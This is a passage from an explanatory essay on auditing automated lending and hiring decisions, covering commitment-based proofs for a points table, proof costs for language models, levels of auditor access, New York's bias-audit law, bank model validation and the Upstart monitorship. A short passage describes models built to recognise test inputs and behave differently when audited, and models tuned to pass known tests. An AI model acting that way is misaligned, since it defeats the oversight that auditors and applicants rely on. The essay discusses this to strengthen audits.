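The lender would also have to open B and C to the applicant, so that she knows they contain her data and her refusal.

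### A worked example

The invented lender's points table is simple enough to show how someone can check a calculation without seeing it. Its four point values are 150 to start with, 3 for income, −2 for credit use and −70 for missed payments. The lender can commit to each value, m, with a Pedersen commitment, named after the cryptographer Torben Pedersen:

C = g^m × h^r (mod p)

Here r is the opening key, p is a very large prime number, and "mod p" means taking the remainder after dividing by p. The numbers g and h are public, but nobody knows which power of g equals h.

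Multiplying two of these commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their numbers, and raising one to the power 40 gives a commitment to 40 times its number. The refused applicant can therefore use her income of 40, her credit use of 60% and her one missed payment to combine the lender's four published commitments:

C₀ × C₁^40 × C₂^60 × C₃

The result is a commitment to 150 + 3 × 40 − 2 × 60 − 70, or 80 points, although she has never seen the table. If the four opening keys are 11, 5, 8 and 20, the key to the result is 11 + 40 × 5 + 60 × 8 + 20 = 711. Real keys are far longer. The lender sends her the numbers 80 and 711, and she checks that g^80 × h^711 equals her own result. If the lender had used a different table for her and reached a different total, it couldn't have found a key that fits. If she does the calculation with no missed payments, the numbers won't match, and she will know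 that the lender has something else on file.

This shortcut works only for weighted sums, and it reveals her score. Four applicants with different enough data could pool their scores and solve for the whole table. A full zero-knowledge proof would reveal only that her score was below the pass mark of 139. It also works for a model with 800 trees, but the software then has to prove every comparison in every tree.

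### What a proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that the lender fixed its rule before it saw the application, and that the rule gives this result for the data on file. If every applicant can check her decision against the same published commitment, the lender has applied one rule to all of them. But the lender has to provide a proof for every decision, or it could approve a manager's relative without following the rule.

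The rule may still be bad. A formula with a postcode penalty passes every check as long as the penalty was in the committed version. The data may also be wrong. If the missed payment belongs to someone else, the proof is still correct, because it shows only that a file with one missed payment gets 80 points.

Kroll and colleagues accept that procedural regularity doesn't make a policy good. They suggest that lenders could also prove particular properties of a model, such as that changing an applicant's gender wouldn't change the score. A model with that property could still treat women worse through a correlated input, such as career breaks. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), the law professor Pauline Kim replied that bias often comes from broader social processes, not the code, so technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory results. The proofs are still useful against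 a lender that breaks its own rules.

The scheme also covers random choices. Suppose the invented lender claims to approve 50 people at random from those it would otherwise refuse, to find out how many repay. It could draw several samples and keep the one that looks safest, which would make its refusals seem less accurate than they are. To prevent this, the lender's software can derive every random choice from one starting number from a public source, such as dice or lottery balls, so that an auditor can repeat the draw.

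### What proofs cost

The amount of computing a proof takes depends mostly on how many calculations it covers. A points table needs a handful of calculations and a model with 800 trees needs several thousand, so proofs for ordinary credit models are probably practical. Researchers have concentrated on neural networks, which need far more. *ZKTorch* (2025) reports producing proofs on a single server for every model in the edge version of MLPerf, a standard industry benchmark, with about the usual accuracy.

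Proofs for large language models take much longer. According to *DiFR* (2025), ZKTorch took about 44 minutes to prove one token from LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion weights. Another system, zkLLM, took 986 seconds to make the commitments and 803 seconds to make the proof for one pass through the 13-billion-weight version. *DiFR* cites an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days for the commitments and 18 for the proofs, and calls such methods impractical for production.

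Some measurements from 2026 are lower. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on Llama-2-7B at 388 seconds to make a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. At that speed, an employer that wanted only a yes or no on each of 10,000 applications a year would need about 45 days of computing on one machine. This is slow but not unreasonable, although commercial screening models are likely to be much larger, and written reasons would add computing time.

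The same paper proposes a faster method, which commits to a full record of the model's calculations in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens a small part of it for inspection. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds. But the proof is about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and it includes some of the model's weights, which a vendor may want to hide.

Another approach, used in *NanoZK* (2026), is to prove a language model's computation one layer at a time. Proving one type of component took about 6.3 seconds, and each proof was under 4 kilobytes. A rival tool that proved everything at once ran out of memory. However, the tests covered small components, and proving the part of each layer that relates words to one another took longer as the model grew.

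A lender might also want to prove how it trained its model, for example that it left out records it had promised not to use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents such proofs for language models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. Its reported times are sums of measurements of separate operations on artificial data, so the time for a complete training run could differ.

### How much an auditor can see

Proofs can't show that a rule is sound, so somebody has to examine the rule. What an auditor can find depends on what the decision-maker lets her see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish these kinds of access:

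| Access | What the auditor gets | What she could check at a lender with 800 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The outputs for any inputs she chooses | Whether changing a postcode changes the score |
| Grey-box | Some internal information | How much certain trees add to a score |
| White-box | The whole model, which she can also modify | Whether any tree uses postcode |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data and internal test results | Whether past borrowers with missed payments had nearly all applied at a branch |

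Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough, for several reasons. There are too many possible inputs to try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter, and her guesses determine what she finds. She can't test a system's parts separately, so she may not notice that a filter is hiding a flaw in the model behind it. A developer that knows the tests can adjust the model to pass them. And when she does find a problem, she can learn little from the outputs about how to fix it.

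With white-box access, an auditor can search systematically for inputs that make a model fail by calculating how its answer responds to small changes in each input. She can also look for evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. If nothing in the model's activations distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, that is better evidence that the chatbot doesn't flatter them than any number of neutral answers.

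The same test would rarely clear a résumé screener, since Tripathy and Buckmann found that a model's activations can differ by the race a name suggests even when its decisions don't. Karvonen and Marks found their hiring gaps from the outputs alone, by changing names. Well-chosen tests with only black-box access can therefore be very informative about this kind of discrimination, and more access would help mainly with problems that nobody has thought to test for. For a credit model, the most useful addition may be training data and documents, which can show which borrowers the lender learned from.

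*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. It points out that an auditor can question an AI system repeatedly, and claims that the answers are guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice. That claim is too strong, because a system can be built to behave differently when it is tested. Volkswagen programmed its engines to defeat emissions tests, and Slack and colleagues showed how a lender could build a model that recognises artificial applications.

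If the lender commits to the exact model that the auditor examined, it could prove that its later decisions came from that model. The commitment would not expose a trick built into the model, so the auditor would also need to read the code.

### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, requires a yearly bias audit of certain automated tools for hiring and promotion. According to DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144*, an independent auditor must do the audit, and the employer must publish the results on its website. The employer must also tell applicants that it uses such a tool, which characteristics the tool assesses, and how to ask for an alternative.

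The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If the software selects 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 30 / 50 = 0.6. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, such as the 0.8 that US regulators use.

Impact ratios give only narrow evidence about outcomes. Software that picked applicants at random would be useless for hiring but would get ratios close to 1. A ratio of 0.6 could result from requiring a nursing licence that the job needs or from penalising certain surnames, and the audit wouldn't show which. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the people selected did the job well. Ratios for a whole tool can hide gaps in particular jobs, as the pymetrics records showed.

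Small groups make the ratio unstable. If only ten Black people apply and the software selects three, their ratio is 0.6, but one more selection would raise it to 0.8. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data reliability and the choice of groups among the problems they met while building software for these audits. They work for an audit firm, so they have a commercial interest in better audits but also practical experience of the law's gaps.

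Few employers seem to have published audits or notices to applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. An outsider can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law, doesn't use such a tool, or has decided that its tool falls outside the legal definition. An employer whose tool produces a bad ratio also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, so the published ratios are probably better than those of the tools in general use. The audits cover only race and gender, so an applicant rejected because of her age or a disability would learn nothing from them.

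In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and its compliance checks. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the city had found one. The comptroller's summary, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the city had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI.

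Enforcement that relies on complaints has a basic weakness, because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about, and the employers most likely to break the audit rule are also likely not to notify applicants. The city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

### How American banks validate models

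Banks check their models much more thoroughly, mainly to protect themselves from losses. From 2011 they followed SR 11-7, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it.

The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, divides validation into three parts. For the invented lender they would work roughly as follows:

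- **Conceptual soundness:** a validator asks why the model uses these three inputs, what assumptions it makes and where the data came from. If the lender used 800 trees, she could use interpretability measures or compare the model with others.
- **Outcomes analysis:** she compares predictions with results, such as whether about 85 of every 100 approved borrowers with an estimate of 0.85 repaid.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** she checks whether the model still works when customers, products or the economy change.

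The first part calls for process evidence and the other two mainly for outcome evidence. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough influence to get it changed. A bank that buys a model may not receive its code, but it is still expected to understand the model's design, data and performance.

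The guidance states that supervisors won't criticise a bank for not following it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the guidance is expected to matter most for banks with over $30 billion in assets and that it excludes generative AI, so a bank that used a language model to judge loan applications would have to work out its own controls. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring, and the agencies plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the old framework, so many may keep their existing practices.

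A more lasting limitation for applicants is that the guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A bank never sees the profit it loses by wrongly refusing an applicant, so a validator could approve the invented lender's model without asking how many refused applicants would have repaid. The validation report is also normally internal, so applicants can't read it.

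### An independent review of an AI lender

Upstart is an American company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers. It agreed to an unusually open review of its lending model with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center. The civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitored the model from 2020 to 2024, working with two technical firms, Sentrana and BLDS, and published four reports.

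The monitor tested whether the model disadvantaged protected groups, then searched for alternative models that would reduce the disadvantage while performing about as well. It also checked whether any input worked as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. In its summary of the final report, Relman Colfax (2024) says it found no quantitative evidence of close stand-ins, but found lower approval rates for Black applicants. It also identified an alternative model that would have reduced the gap and was probably workable. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) adds that the monitor found no disparities in prices.

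These results show why an audit needs more than one kind of evidence. Checking only the inputs would have turned up no problem with the model, and checking only approval rates would have revealed the gap but not whether Upstart could avoid it. The search for an alternative addressed that question.

The search also showed that a model that keeps changing is hard to audit. Upstart updated its model before the monitor, Relman Colfax, had finished the analyses for its third report. Relman Colfax therefore couldn't recommend adopting the specific alternative it had found, and instead recommended that Upstart apply the same search to its current and future models.

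Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but rejected the alternative model, which it said would reduce the accuracy of its predictions unacceptably. It proposed a model of its own instead. According to the joint statement published by Upstart, the monitor did not validate the company's claims about its proposed model, and the parties reached an impasse.

They disagreed about what counts as performing equally well. Suppose the existing model ranks 75.0% of pairs of borrowers correctly, an alternative ranks 74.7% correctly, and either figure could be off by half a percentage point. The monitor wanted to account for this uncertainty, which would make the two models comparable. American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* (2024) quotes the monitor's warning about tests that reject any alternative whose performance isn't exactly equal.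 A lender using that standard could reject nearly every fairer model because of differences that may be due to chance.

Upstart's position is also reasonable, because a difference that one test can't distinguish from chance may still be real and could cost a lot of money across many loans. More test data would narrow the uncertainty, but someone would still have to decide how much accuracy a smaller gap is worth, which no audit can settle. The question also matters less legally now, because the duty to adopt such alternatives comes from the disparate-impact doctrine that the CFPB has since removed from Regulation B.

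### Who checks the auditor

In New York, an auditor tests the employer's tool, and the city checks whether the employer published the audit. The state comptroller checked the city's work and found problems the city had missed, but few of the thousands of audits and models in use will be checked that closely.

When an employer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor also has an incentive to be lenient, because a reputation for finding problems may drive away clients. Upstart's monitor had less reason to be lenient, because it worked under an agreement with two advocacy groups and published its findings, including those that Upstart disputed.

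Casper and colleagues look to financial auditing for remedies. In the United States, auditors of public companies must register with an oversight board and follow common standards, and the law restricts their conflicts of interest. AI audits have no comparable system. Casper and colleagues also recommend that auditors disclose their methods and level of access, because a finding of no bias is much weaker evidence when the auditor saw only a table of selection rates.

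Zero-knowledge proofs reduce the need to trust an auditor, but only about whether the lender applied the model it committed to. An applicant can check this with software from any source she chooses. She still has to trust the people who wrote the software and the mathematicians who vouch for the method. Kroll and colleagues expect that courts would want proof that the method is reliable before accepting it as evidence.

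### What can stay secret

Decision-makers have some good reasons for secrecy. Competitors could copy a published formula and applicants could game it, and publishing the training data would expose customers' finances. Kroll and colleagues point out that gaming is a bigger danger for inputs, such as a credit limit, that people can easily change without changing what the lender wants to measure.

None of these reasons justifies hiding a model from an auditor. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to give auditors access to a model without leaking it. An auditor can work in a secure room at the company, as nuclear inspectors do at power plants, or send her tests to the company's servers without being able to copy the model. She can also develop the tests on a mock version and have the company run them on the real one. Confidentiality agreements can cover what she learns, as they already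 do for employees.

The reasons for secrecy also don't apply to the applicant's own file. Showing her the missed payment reveals nothing about other customers and almost nothing about the formula. Telling her that software assessed her, which version it was and who tested it reveals just as little. In harder cases, such as when an applicant needs the weights to show that her score is wrong, an authority or court could decide what to disclose, as in the European court's approach to trade secrets.
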